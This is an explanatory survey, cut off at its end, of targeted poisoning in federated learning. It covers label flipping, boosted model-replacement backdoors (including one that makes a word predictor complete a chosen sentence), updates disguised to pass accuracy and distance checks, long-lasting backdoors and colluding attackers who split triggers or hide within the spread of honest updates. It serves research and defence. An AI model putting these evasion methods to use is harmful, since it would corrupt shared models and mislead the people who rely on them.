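# Targeted poisoning of federated learning by several attackers, and clustering defences when participants differ

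## What is federated learning, and how can a participant poison it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or factories each train a copy of the model on the data they hold. They send back only an update, which is the change training made to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A central server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it out again. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and the standard procedure. Its main examples were photographs and typed text on mobile phones, which are useful for training but people have good reason not to upload.

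Since the server never receives the participants' data, it cannot check what a participant trained on, or whether the participant trained at all. One or more participants can therefore poison the shared model by sending updates meant to make it go wrong. One family of defences groups the updates by similarity and keeps the groups that look honest, but this is difficult because honest participants also differ from each other.

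*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, divides federations into cross-device and cross-silo. A cross-device federation may span up to ten billion phones or sensors, most of them unavailable at any given moment. Google's Gboard keyboard is the best-known example. A cross-silo federation typically joins 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals, insurers or manufacturers, that are almost always available. Some federations of either kind consist of cyber-physical systems, in which computation monitors or controls physical equipment such as a power grid, a production line or a vehicle. A wrong output in these systems can open a breaker or stop a machine, whereas on a phone keyboard it would only suggest a wrong word.

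### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, and Avent and colleagues divide each round into five steps. The server first selects participants; phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on free wi-fi. It then sends them the current parameters and a training program. Each participant runs the program on its own data. The program is usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error on that batch. The server then collects and combines the results, often dropping the slowest devices once enough others have reported. Finally, it applies the combined change to the shared model. A typical application on phones selects 50 to 5,000 devices per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds.

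The standard rule for the combining step is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Let $w_t$ be the shared parameters at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ the set of selected participants, and $w_{t+1}^k$ the parameters that participant $k$ holds after local training. Its update is the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k ,$$

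where $n_k$ is the number of examples that participant $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over the selected participants. McMahan and colleagues average the models $w_{t+1}^k$ where this formula averages the updates, but the weights $n_k/n$ sum to one, so the result is the same.

Suppose ten participants all train in every round and hold the same amount of data, so each has weight 1/10. Suppose also that every honest update has length about 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all parameters. Each honest participant then moves the shared model by about 0.1. If all ten updates point in the same direction, the model moves by about 1. If they are all perpendicular, which is roughly what happens when participants have nothing in common, the model moves by only $\sqrt{10}/10$, or about 0.32.

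A corrupted participant in this federation has a weight of 1/10, like everyone else, but the formula doesn't limit the length or direction of what it sends. Where participants hold different amounts of data, a participant can also gain weight by overstating $n_k$ if the server cannot check it. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists participants who train on a small dataset and claim it is large, though their aim is to collect a bigger reward.

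### How participants differ

Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every batch looks like a random draw from the same pool. Federated data are almost never IID, and researchers call them non-IID or heterogeneous. Avent and colleagues write $P_i(x, y)$ for the probability that participant $i$ holds an input $x$ with label $y$, and classify the differences between participants by which part of this distribution changes.

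Participants may have different proportions of each label. Kangaroos, for example, appear almost only in photographs from Australia and from zoos. The inputs may also differ while the rule connecting them to labels stays the same, as when two people write the same word with a different slant and stroke width. The same label may cover things that look different, such as parked cars in January, which are under snow in some places and not in others. The hardest case is probably the reverse, where two participants attach different labels to the same input, for example because they disagree about whether a sentence is friendly. No single shared model can then match both participants' labels.

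Participants also differ in their equipment and in how much data they have, and FedAvg gives more weight to updates from participants with more data. In cross-device settings, Avent and colleagues expect 5 percent or more of the devices in a round to fail or drop out. If the server stops waiting for slow phones, it receives fewer updates from their owners. Phones also tend to qualify for training at night, so the time of a round partly determines which time zones its participants come from.

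Most experiments reproduce only the first of these differences, the one in labels. Researchers take a public image collection and divide it unevenly among simulated participants. A crude method gives each participant images from just one or two classes. Researchers now more commonly draw the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of proportions that add up to one. A concentration parameter, $\alpha$, controls how uneven the lists are.

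Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew one such list for each of 100 participants. They gave each participant 500 training images from CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Participants' class mixes become identical as $\alpha$ grows without limit, while each participant holds a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero. In the most skewed settings, plain FedAvg reached 30.1 percent accuracy, against 86.0 percent for a model trained on all the data in one place. Accuracy rose to 76.9 percent when the server carried over part of the previous rounds' movement into each update. Nobody was attacking this federation, so a poor or unstable model is not in itself a sign of poisoning.

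A second version of the method draws one list for each class and divides that class among the participants accordingly. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, illustrate it with five participants and the draw 0.15, 0.52, 0.10, 0.20, 0.03. The second participant receives 52 percent of the images of that class and the fifth receives 3 percent. After a separate draw for each class, the participants differ in both the total amount of data and the mix of classes, unlike in the experiment of Hsu and colleagues, where only the mix differed.

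We can measure how uneven a given $\alpha$ makes a participant's data by the chance that two of their examples share a label. With ten classes and the same $\alpha$ for each, this chance is $(1+\alpha)/(1+10\alpha)$, which is 55 percent for $\alpha = 0.1$, 25 percent for $\alpha = 0.5$, and just over 10 percent for $\alpha = 100$. A perfectly even mix would give 10 percent.

Papers define $\alpha$ differently, though, so its values can't always be compared directly. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by the overall class proportions, each of which is 1/10 in their data, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) multiplies it by 1 for every class. With ten classes, an $\alpha$ of 5 in the first notation is the same as 0.5 in the second. Papers also use different labels for the same value. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* calls 0.5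 severe heterogeneity, while Nguyen and colleagues classify it as moderate. The studies they tabulate use values from 0.01 to 10,000.

A Dirichlet split with a fixed $\alpha$ changes little besides label proportions. Nguyen and colleagues warn that testing on it tends to overestimate accuracy and stability compared with real deployments, and they recommend natural splits, such as grouping handwritten characters by writer. Raj and colleagues find that most robustness studies test a single non-IID setting, usually a simple label skew, although the same defence can behave very differently under another split.

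### Kinds of poisoning

An attacker can intervene at two points. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, and the participant's software then computes an update from them in the prescribed way. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself, either on the device or on its way to the server. Model poisoning can do anything to the shared model that data poisoning can, since the attacker could compute the same update and send it. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger, meaning that it can also do things data poisoning cannot, but they knew of no formal statement to that effect. The practical advantage of data poisoning is that it requires much less access. Somebody who can relabel files or tamper with a sensor may have no way into the training software, so many more participants may be open to data poisoning than to model poisoning.

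Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse in general or to stop it from converging. A targeted attack causes specific errors that the attacker has chosen and leaves other behaviour intact. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and handles everything else normally. The two categories can overlap, because an attack that targets one feature has an untargeted effect if that feature occurs in every test image.

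Label flipping and backdoors are the most common targeted attacks in experiments. In label flipping, the attacker relabels the training examples of one class as another, say every handwritten 7 as a 1, so that the shared model will misread ordinary sevens. (Shuffling labels at random gives an untargeted version.) A backdoor is meant to cause an error only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch of pixels in one corner, so anyone who knows the trigger can produce the error at will. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a feature that occurs naturally, such as green paint on a car, so nobody needs to tamper with the input when the model is in use.

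Researchers use the word "backdoor" in different ways. Avent and colleagues treat it as a synonym for "targeted", which makes flipping labels from 7 to 1 a backdoor too. The narrower use, which reserves the word for attacks with a trigger, separates two attacks that behave differently under testing. Testing the model on ordinary sevens will reveal the label flipping, but a backdoor will not show up unless the test includes the trigger. The two terms can still apply to the same attack, because "label flipping" describes how the data is corrupted and "backdoor" describes how the finished model behaves. An attacker may well plant a backdoor by adding the patch to some training images and changing their labels.

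### Measuring an attack

Researchers measure a targeted attack with two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs that the poisoned model classifies as the attacker wants, such as sevens it reads as ones or images with the patch that it assigns to the attacker's class. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly.

Neither attack success rate nor accuracy means much alone. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images, and 50 of them show green cars. If a model classifies all 50 as birds, the attack success rate is 100 percent, yet the attack lowers its accuracy by at most half a percentage point. If the trigger is an added patch, the ordinary test images do not contain it, so accuracy may not change at all. Avent and colleagues point out that even measuring accuracy separately for each participant may not reveal a backdoor.

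The opposite mistake is to report only that a defence lowered the attack success rate. A defence can do this by excluding many honest participants along with the attackers, and some of the resulting harm should show up in main-task accuracy. The success rate without an attack is also useful for comparison. If a clean model already misclassifies 8 percent of sevens as ones, then a rate of 10 percent after label flipping means the attack had almost no effect.

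### What a threat model has to state

Both numbers depend on how much power the experimenters gave the attacker. A threat model describes that power. For poisoning in federated learning, it has to cover at least how many participants are corrupted, how often the server selects them, what they know, whether they communicate, and whether they know the defence.

The number of corrupted participants and how often the server selects them should be considered together. In the federation of ten, three corrupted participants make up 30 percent of every round, which is realistic for a cross-silo federation, where most members take part each time. When the participants are phones, selection matters as much as the number corrupted. If 1 percent of a very large population is corrupted and the server picks 100 devices at random, a round contains one corrupted device on average, but about 37 percent of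 rounds contain none. If one phone in a million is corrupted and the server selects 1,000 phones in each of 1,000 rounds, that phone takes part once on average. A study that puts the same attackers into every round therefore makes an assumption about how the federation selects participants, as well as about the attackers.

A corrupted participant normally knows the shared model, because the server sends it out for training. Avent and colleagues add that a participant from an earlier round may hold only an outdated copy. Participants do not normally receive each other's data or individual updates, but some studies assume the attacker has these too. This is a considerable advantage, because an attacker who can see honest updates can match their size and spread.

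Corrupted participants may also act without any contact, coordinate within one round, or pass information from earlier participants to later ones. One attacker may also register many false identities, known as a Sybil attack, which makes coordination trivial. In the broad sense, a multi-party attack covers all of these cases, including participants who share a malicious aim but never communicate.

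Research on poisoning by participants usually assumes an honest server, but an honest server does not always see individual updates. Some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. A defence that compares individual updates cannot work under this protocol without modification.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. This is different from what Avent and colleagues call adaptability, which is the ability to change an attack during training. An attacker may know the defence in full but have to fix the attack in advance, or may adjust the attack every round without knowing what the server does. Experiments can easily leave out the attacker's knowledge of the defence, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Avent and colleagues report that many defences that try to filter poisoned examples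 out of the training data remained vulnerable once attackers adapted to them.

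## How does one participant plant a targeted error in the shared model?

The simplest way to poison the shared model is to mislabel some training data, but a single participant who does this usually achieves very little because averaging dilutes their update. The attacker can offset this by enlarging the update before sending it. An enlarged update is easy to notice, so much of the later work on these attacks is about disguising it.

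### Label flipping

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, measured how well label flipping works without such enlargement. They divided two image collections, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), at random among 50 participants, so the data were IID. The server picked 5 participants in each of 200 rounds. The malicious participants relabelled all their examples of the attacked class, for instance every dog as a cat.

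The measure was recall on the attacked class, the share of its test images that the model still classifies correctly. This differs slightly from the attack success rate, because a dog misclassified as a horse also lowers recall. The table shows the average drop in recall over ten runs when the attackers relabelled dogs as cats.

| Share of participants who are malicious | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
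|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of recall on dogs, in percentage points | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

A single attacker among the 50 participants (2%) took part in about one round in ten and had no measurable effect on the dog class. In the three tests on clothing, a single attacker lowered the attacked class's score by at most 0.6 points.

With 40 percent of participants malicious, the model no longer recognised any dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 percent. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying all of them should lower accuracy by about 7 points. Part of the difference probably comes from cats, because a model that labels more images "cat" also gets more of the actual cats right. With 10 percent of participants malicious, recall on cats rose by 3 points, while the other eight classes together changed by less than 0.2.

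The most damaging pair of classes for an attacker to choose is hard to predict. In the experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, the clean model mistook dogs for cats 200 times and airplanes for birds only 16 times, but relabelling airplanes as birds did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats in four of the six comparisons they describe.

Late attacks could do more lasting damage than early ones. When the attackers stopped at round 75, recall quickly returned to about what it would have been without them, although a few runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds. When they started at round 75, the damage could last to the end of training, depending largely on whether any malicious participants took part in the final round. Final recall on dogs was 57.5 percent if at least one did and 73.1 percent if none did. With 5 malicious participants among 50, about 42 percent of rounds include at least one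 of them. An attacker can improve these odds by keeping devices plugged in and online when honest participants are using their phones. When at least 10 percent of participants were malicious and the server selected them more often than honest ones, recall losses could exceed 20 points.

More recent results suggest that label flipping is weaker still when the model is already good. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) started from a model that classified simple sketches with 97.5 percent accuracy and let ten participants with non-IID data retrain only its last layer, about 1 percent of the parameters. Label flipping became effective only when the attackers relabelled most of their examples of the source class. A backdoor with a pixel trigger succeeded 21.9 percent of the time with three malicious participants, and only 54.7 percent of the time when all ten were malicious.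 They attribute an attack's strength to how much poisoned data reaches the average, which can differ a lot from the nominal share of attackers.

### Boosting

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* that a lone attacker can do little by poisoning data. They gave one of ten participants up to 1,000 copies of a single mislabelled image, and the shared model still classified the image correctly.

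The reason is simple arithmetic. In a federation of ten participants with equal weights, where participant $a$ is the attacker, FedAvg gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\,\Delta_a + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k \neq a}\Delta_k .$$

Suppose the attacker has trained on poisoned data and found a change $d$ that would produce the error if the server added all of it to $w_t$. If they send $d$, the model moves by only $d/10$ in that direction. To move it by exactly $d$, they would have to send

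$$\Delta_a = 10d - \sum_{k \neq a}\Delta_k \;\approx\; 10d .$$

The attacker can't see the honest updates in the sum, so it usually ignores them and sends $10d$. This approximation is good when those updates largely cancel out, and worse when they point the same way, as they tend to early in training. If $d$ and the honest updates each have length 1, the attacker's update has length 10. In general, an attacker whose update has weight $p$ has to multiply it by $1/p$, which is called boosting.

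Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used boosting for what they called model replacement. The attacker trains a complete model $X$ that performs the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor, and then sends

$$\Delta_a = \gamma\,(X - w_t), \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta},$$

so that the next shared model is approximately $X$. Here $n$ is the number of participants in the whole federation and $\eta$ is a server setting that controls how far each round moves the model. Every update therefore has weight $\eta/n$. In both of their experiments $\gamma$ came to about 100, once with 100 participants and $\eta = 1$, and once with some 80,000 participants and $\eta = 800$. An attacker who knows neither number can raise the factor a little each round and test whether the shared model has picked up the backdoor. Smaller factors than $n/\eta$ often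 work too.

In the image experiment, the attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. In the text experiment, which used Reddit posts, one aim was to make a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". A single attacker in a single round immediately pushed the success rate to almost 100 percent without affecting main-task accuracy. With data poisoning alone, the same attacker achieved nothing. The evidence on images is narrow. CIFAR-10 contains only 30 green cars, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested each backdoor on rotated and cropped versions of three images. They also made sure that only the attacker had training images with the chosen feature.

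Boosting also reduced the number of attackers needed in a longer campaign. On CIFAR-10, attackers who controlled 1 percent of the participants did as well as data poisoners who controlled 20 percent. On Reddit, 0.01 percent of the participants, or about eight people, were enough for an average success rate of 50 percent, against 2.5 percent for data poisoning. (The introduction to the paper gives 400 data poisoners, which would be about 0.5 percent.)

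### Disguising the update

A server that can see individual updates will easily notice one that is far too long, and it can also shrink every update to a maximum length. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested that an attacker could boost the update only up to the limit or, if they know what the server's detector measures, add a penalty for it to the training objective. In a test with a length limit, added noise and 1,000 participants per round, the backdoor still worked for some sentences when 5 percent of them were malicious. Stricter limits stopped the backdoor but also made the model's ordinary predictions worse.

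Bhagoji and colleagues, working at about the same time, considered a server that makes two checks. The first is whether the model becomes much less accurate when the server adds one participant's update to it on its own. The second is whether that update lies unusually far from the others. They had the attacker choose an update that minimises

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{target}} \;+\; L_{\text{ordinary}} \;+\; \rho\,\bigl\lVert \Delta_a - \bar\Delta_{t-1} \bigr\rVert .$$

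$L_{\text{target}}$ is the loss, or prediction error, on the chosen inputs when they carry the attacker's labels. The factor $\lambda$, set to 10, provides the boost. $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the loss on the attacker's correctly labelled data, and keeping it low is meant to get the update past the accuracy check. The last term, with a small weight $\rho$ of 0.0001, keeps the update close to $\bar\Delta_{t-1}$, the honest participants' average update from the previous round. An attacker selected in every round can calculate this average by subtracting their own contribution from the change in the shared model. This method boosts only the part of the update that causes the error, whereas model replacement enlarges the whole update.

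The main test had ten participants, who were all selected in every round, with IID data from Fashion-MNIST. The attacker wanted the model to classify one particular sandal as a sneaker. Plain boosting succeeded with near certainty within a few rounds, but the attacker's update failed the accuracy check every time. An update built from all three terms passed in 10 of 15 rounds.

Bhagoji and colleagues replaced the single objective with alternating minimisation to get past the checks almost every time. The attacker takes a training step that lowers the loss on the sandal and boosts that step by multiplying it by $\lambda$. The attacker then takes ten steps that lower the ordinary loss and the distance from the honest average. Because ten of these steps follow each boosted one, they can repair most of the damage it does. The attacker repeats this cycle several times and sends the total change.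 These updates passed the accuracy check, and their distances from honest updates overlapped with the distances between honest updates. The error took hold more slowly. By round 4, the model's confidence in the wrong label was 0.88, compared with 0.99 with plain boosting. It rose to 1.0 when the attacker used earlier rounds to estimate the honest updates and allowed for them.

They also attacked two rules designed to replace averaging. Under Krum, the server adopts the single update closest to its neighbours. Krum doesn't average updates, so the attacker needed a boost of only 2. Krum selected the update from alternating minimisation in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model learned the error while remaining accurate. It selected the plainly boosted update more often, in 34 rounds, but that update wrecked the model's accuracy. The second rule, the coordinate-wise median, takes the middle value of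 each parameter separately. Against it, plain poisoning without any boost gave a confidence of about 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, while alternating minimisation failed, so an attacker would benefit from knowing which rule the server uses.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found Krum easy to exploit once training had nearly converged, because an attacker can submit a backdoored model very close to the current one. The median protected better against model replacement, but it lowered their word predictor's accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 percent even without an attack.

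Most of Bhagoji and colleagues' results concern a single image, which is a much smaller aim than misclassifying every sandal. When they targeted ten images at once, plain boosting harmed the model's general accuracy, but alternating minimisation did not. On the other hand, the IID data made the attack harder to hide, because honest updates then resemble each other closely.

Attacks from a single participant have improved since then. *DOPA* (2025) reports a backdoor planted by one malicious participant whose success rate stayed close to 100 percent over 2,000 rounds under several defences. The backdoor remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values of each parameter before averaging.

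### Why a planted error fades

The two groups of 2018 criticised each other's methods. Bhagoji and colleagues argued that model replacement doesn't work before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that errors planted with the other method fade so quickly that the attacker has to take part in every round. Each group's own experiments gave some support to the other's criticism. When Bhagoji and colleagues increased the federation to 100 participants and selected ten at random, the error disappeared in some rounds without the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted very early in training faded fast.

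Errors fade because honest participants keep training the poisoned model. If their data include correctly labelled examples of the inputs that the attacker targeted, each one pushes the model back towards the right answer. Label flipping wears off quickly in an IID federation because nearly all honest participants have examples of dogs labelled as dogs.

Honest data may contain nothing that contradicts a backdoor with an unusual trigger, but the backdoor can still fade by accident. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a backdoor that depends on one parameter, which the attacker has increased. If honest participants also use this parameter for the ordinary task, any later round may reduce it again, so the backdoor's chance of surviving shrinks with every round.

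A backdoor should then last longer when honest updates make smaller changes to the parameters that encode it, and the results of Bagdasaryan and colleagues fit this. Early in training, honest participants are learning common patterns, so their combined update is large and overwrites the backdoor. Later their updates mostly cancel out, and backdoors tend to last much longer. The green-car backdoor faded faster than the striped-wall one, probably because green cars look more like the honest participants' cars. In the word predictor, 94 percent of the parameters represent individual words, and each participant changes only the word parameters for words in its own text. Backdoors with rare trigger sentences therefore tended to last.

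Zhang and colleagues used this explanation to design an attack. Their attacker identifies the parameters of the shared model that changed most in the previous round and avoids changing them. In a test on Reddit posts, the success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50 percent 11 rounds after the attacker left and reached zero after 24. The modified backdoor's success rate stayed above 50 percent for 67 rounds. In both cases, the attacker took part in at least 40 rounds rather than just one, holding one of the ten places each time.

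Newer backdoors last far longer in the experiments that introduced them. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious participants could attack during a 100-round window, and the success rate stayed above 90 percent for more than 900 rounds afterwards in a federation without defences. The method is designed to fit the backdoor to features the model has already learned, so that ordinary training is less likely to undo it. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the attackers after 400 rounds. Zhang and colleagues' older attack then faded gradually, while a backdoor whose trigger the attackers had optimised during training remained stable over a run of more than 1,000 rounds.

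Conflict with honest data still affects newer attacks. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) compared several kinds of backdoor and found that success rates dropped slightly whenever only honest participants were training. On CIFAR-10, the drop was larger for the kind that conflicted more with honest updates. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studied triggers that depend on the context of a surveillance image, concluded that honest training alone could not remove a backdoor.

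These lifespans are hard to compare because the studies use different thresholds. Zhang and colleagues count a backdoor as gone when its success rate falls below 50 percent, while *STAIN-FL* uses the point where the rate settles below 25 percent. A backdoor that is gone by the first standard might still work on nearly half of the triggered inputs.

### Generated training images

In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) returned to data poisoning and tried to make it harder to detect by changing the images as well as the labels. Their setting is industrial inspection, with photographs of steel defects, power-line faults and material textures. The attacker trains a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images for a requested label and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Normally the discriminator learns to accept real images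 with their correct labels. Here the attacker also trains it to accept real images of the source class with the target label. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator accepts, so when the attacker requests the target label, it produces images that resemble the source class, already mislabelled and ready for training.

The attacker has to decide when to stop training the generator. If they stop too early, the images show too little of the source class for the shared model to learn the false association. If they continue too long, the images become nearly identical to real ones, and the attack turns into ordinary label flipping, which conflicts directly with honest data. Liu and colleagues chose 200 training iterations.

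Across the three collections, the attack's average success rate was 83.97 percent. (The abstract wrongly gives this number as the gain over earlier attacks, which was actually between 15.6 and 30.8 percentage points.) Average accuracy was 85.1 percent, almost 9 points below that of the clean models, and a server might well notice the drop. The poisoned updates were better disguised than this drop suggests. When Liu and colleagues reduced the models trained on power-line images to two dimensions, the average poisoned model was roughly six times closer to the average honest one than with earlier attacks.

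The attack also did better against defences, but Liu and colleagues tested each defence on only one collection:

| Defence and images | Label flipping (Tolpegin and colleagues) | Boosting with disguise (Bhagoji and colleagues) | PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, textures | 15.0% | 10.0% | 75.0% |
| RLR, which adjusts the server's learning rate, steel defects | 25.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| FLAME, a clustering defence, power-line faults | 8.7% | 13.0% | 56.5% |

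The table cannot show which defence is best because each row uses different images. Some test sets are also very small. The rates in the last row correspond to 2, 3 and 13 of 23 images, so a few images more or less would change them considerably. In the row for steel defects, the attack reduced accuracy from the clean model's 94.4 percent to 77.3 percent.

The attackers in these experiments did not need to boost their updates because they controlled 40 percent of the participants. Increasing the scaling factor above 1 raised the success rate but reduced accuracy too much to be worthwhile.

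## What do several attackers gain by working together?

Several attackers can share the boost between them, so each of their updates stands out less. In the federation of ten, a lone attacker has to send $10d$ to move the shared model by $d$. Suppose instead that an adversary controls four of the ten participants and has them all send the same update. Together they have a weight of 4/10, so each needs to send only

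$$\Delta_a \approx \frac{10}{4}\,d = 2.5\,d ,$$

if they again ignore the honest updates. In general, $m$ attackers among $n$ participants with equal weights each multiply $d$ by $n/m$. If $d$ has length 1, each of the four updates is 2.5 times as long as an honest one. A server could still notice that, but it is far less conspicuous than an update ten times too long.

The number of attackers matters even more if the server shrinks every update to a length of at most 1. One attacker can move the model by 0.1 per round, while four can move it by up to 0.4. The six honest participants move it by $\sqrt{6}/10$, or about 0.24, if their updates are perpendicular, and by 0.6 if they all agree. So four attackers can move the model further than the honest majority when the honest updates point in very different directions.

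The attackers move the model by 0.4 only if their updates point the same way. Four perpendicular updates of length 1 would move it by 0.2. The attackers also have to agree on the size of their updates. If each of them sent $10d$, unaware of the others, the model would move by $4d$, which could greatly reduce its ordinary accuracy and expose the attack.

Random selection makes the right size hard to know in advance. Suppose the server picks five of the ten participants each round, giving each a weight of 1/5. Exactly two attackers take part in about 48 percent of rounds, and the right factor is then 2.5. One or three take part in another 48 percent, when the right factor is 5 or 1.7 respectively. Attackers can adjust the factor each round if they can tell each other that they have been selected.

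Chen, Tian, Liao and Yu (2021) studied this kind of cooperation in *Towards Multi-Party Targeted Model Poisoning Attacks against Federated Learning Systems*. In their targeted attack, the attackers poison the updates rather than the training data. Other researchers have found ways for attackers to cooperate beyond sharing a boost.

### Splitting a trigger

Xie and colleagues introduced the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) in 2020. In this targeted attack, each attacker plants a different part of the trigger. Suppose the trigger is four short bars in the corner of an image. The first attacker adds only the first bar to some training images, the second adds only the second bar, and so on, and all four relabel their altered images as the same class. Averaging their updates gives a shared model that associates every bar with that class. To use the backdoor, someone shows the model an image with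 all four bars. Each attacker therefore alters their training images less than they would by adding the full trigger.

According to *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025), splitting the trigger among attackers gives a higher attack success rate than having each one plant the whole trigger, but the advantage is brief once honest participants continue training. A later method, the full combination backdoor attack (FCBA), makes the backdoor last longer by also using combinations of parts. For example, one attacker might plant the first and third parts, and another the last three. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts. Excluding the empty combination and the full trigger, four parts give 14 combinations and nine give 510, so an adversary using nine parts would need to control hundreds of participants.

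Feng and colleagues designed SADBA to keep most of this benefit with fewer attackers. It uses a statistical method called Latin hypercube sampling to spread the combinations evenly over the available attackers. The researchers report that this lowers the minimum share of malicious participants by up to 98.2 percent, from 510 attackers to 9 for a trigger in nine parts. The attackers also choose where to put the trigger in each image so that the model's internal representation of the altered image is close to that of the target class. They then keep the poisoned images whose effect on the model agrees best with the average effect of all the poisoned images.

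SADBA requires much more contact between attackers than handing out trigger parts in advance. In each round, the attackers the server has selected compare how well they have learned the backdoor and adjust their training speed. They also divide the boost by the number of attackers in the round, as in the calculation above. The published algorithm seems to have an error, because it speeds up attackers whose backdoor loss is below average. Its stated purpose is to help the slow attackers catch up, and those would have above-average losses.

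Feng and colleagues report that their attack raised the success rate by an average of 29.7 percent over earlier methods on three collections of small images, while using a 14.3 percent lower share of malicious participants. Their adversary has considerable resources, including access to the data of all compromised participants and extra images that resemble the honest participants' data.

### Hiding in the spread of honest updates

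Attackers can also cooperate to find out how much honest updates vary. A lone attacker can train honestly on their own data to see what an honest update looks like, but can't estimate the spread from one example. Four attackers who each do this can use their four examples to estimate the average and standard deviation of every parameter's change, and then choose a malicious update that lies within the normal range.

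*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) is based on this idea. The attackers start from the estimated honest average and shift every parameter by a small multiple of its standard deviation. A small shift can be enough to determine the result when the server uses the median. Suppose that, for one parameter in the federation of ten, the six honest values follow a normal distribution and the four attackers all send a value 0.43 standard deviations below its mean. About a third of honest values are even lower, which is two out of six on average. In a typical round, the sorted list therefore has two honest values, then the four malicious ones, then the other four honest ones. The median is the average of the fifth and sixth values, which both come from attackers.

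Measuring the distance of whole updates doesn't help the server much here. Suppose the model has $N$ parameters, and honest updates vary independently in each one with standard deviation $\sigma$. An honest update is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$ away from the honest average, while the malicious one is only $0.43\,\sigma\sqrt{N}$ away. A rule such as Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, may therefore select the malicious update over the honest ones. The individual shifts are small, but the attackers coordinate them, so unlike honest deviations they don't cancel out when the server averages the updates.

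Baruch and colleagues used the method both for untargeted attacks that stop a model from learning and for targeted attacks that plant backdoors. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) considered only untargeted attacks. They argued that the attack in *A Little Is Enough* could do more harm without being detected, and looked for the largest change that would still escape detection.

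Their Min-Max attack is meant for an adversary who doesn't know the server's rule. The malicious update is

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \bar\Delta - \gamma\,u ,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average of the honest updates that the attackers know or have computed for themselves, and $u$ is a harmful direction of length 1, such as that of $\bar\Delta$ itself. The attackers then make $\gamma$ as large as possible subject to

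$$\max_i \lVert \Delta_{\text{mal}} - \Delta_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert .$$

In words, the malicious update may not be further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

In the federation of ten, suppose the six honest updates have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the attackers know them all. Any two of them are $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, apart, and their average has length 0.41. The constraint allows $\gamma$ to reach 1.08, so each attacker sends an update of length 0.67 that points directly opposite the honest average. This is shorter than an honest update, so a length limit of 1 would not affect it. When the server averages all ten updates, the four malicious ones still slightly outweigh the six honest ones, and the model moves about 0.02 in the wrong direction. If the honest updates were all identical,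 the right-hand side of the constraint would be zero and the attackers could do nothing.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested attackers who could not see honest participants' updates and had to estimate them from clean data on the devices they controlled. On CIFAR-10, their attacks lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points without knowledge of the server's rule for combining updates, and by 45.6 points with it. *A Little Is Enough* lowered it by 30.0 points. In this test, knowing the rule helped very little once the attackers had a good estimate of how much honest updates varied.

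The results do not apply directly to targeted attacks. An attacker could apply the same distance limit to an update that contains a backdoor, but the limit might be too tight for the backdoor to work. However, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2023) combined collusion and stealth in a backdoor attack in *Poisoning with Cerberus*.

Sending the same update can also expose the attackers, because four identical updates are at distance zero from each other, which practically never happens among honest participants. The attackers can add random noise to each copy, but if they add too little, their updates still form an unusually tight group.

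### Adding fake participants

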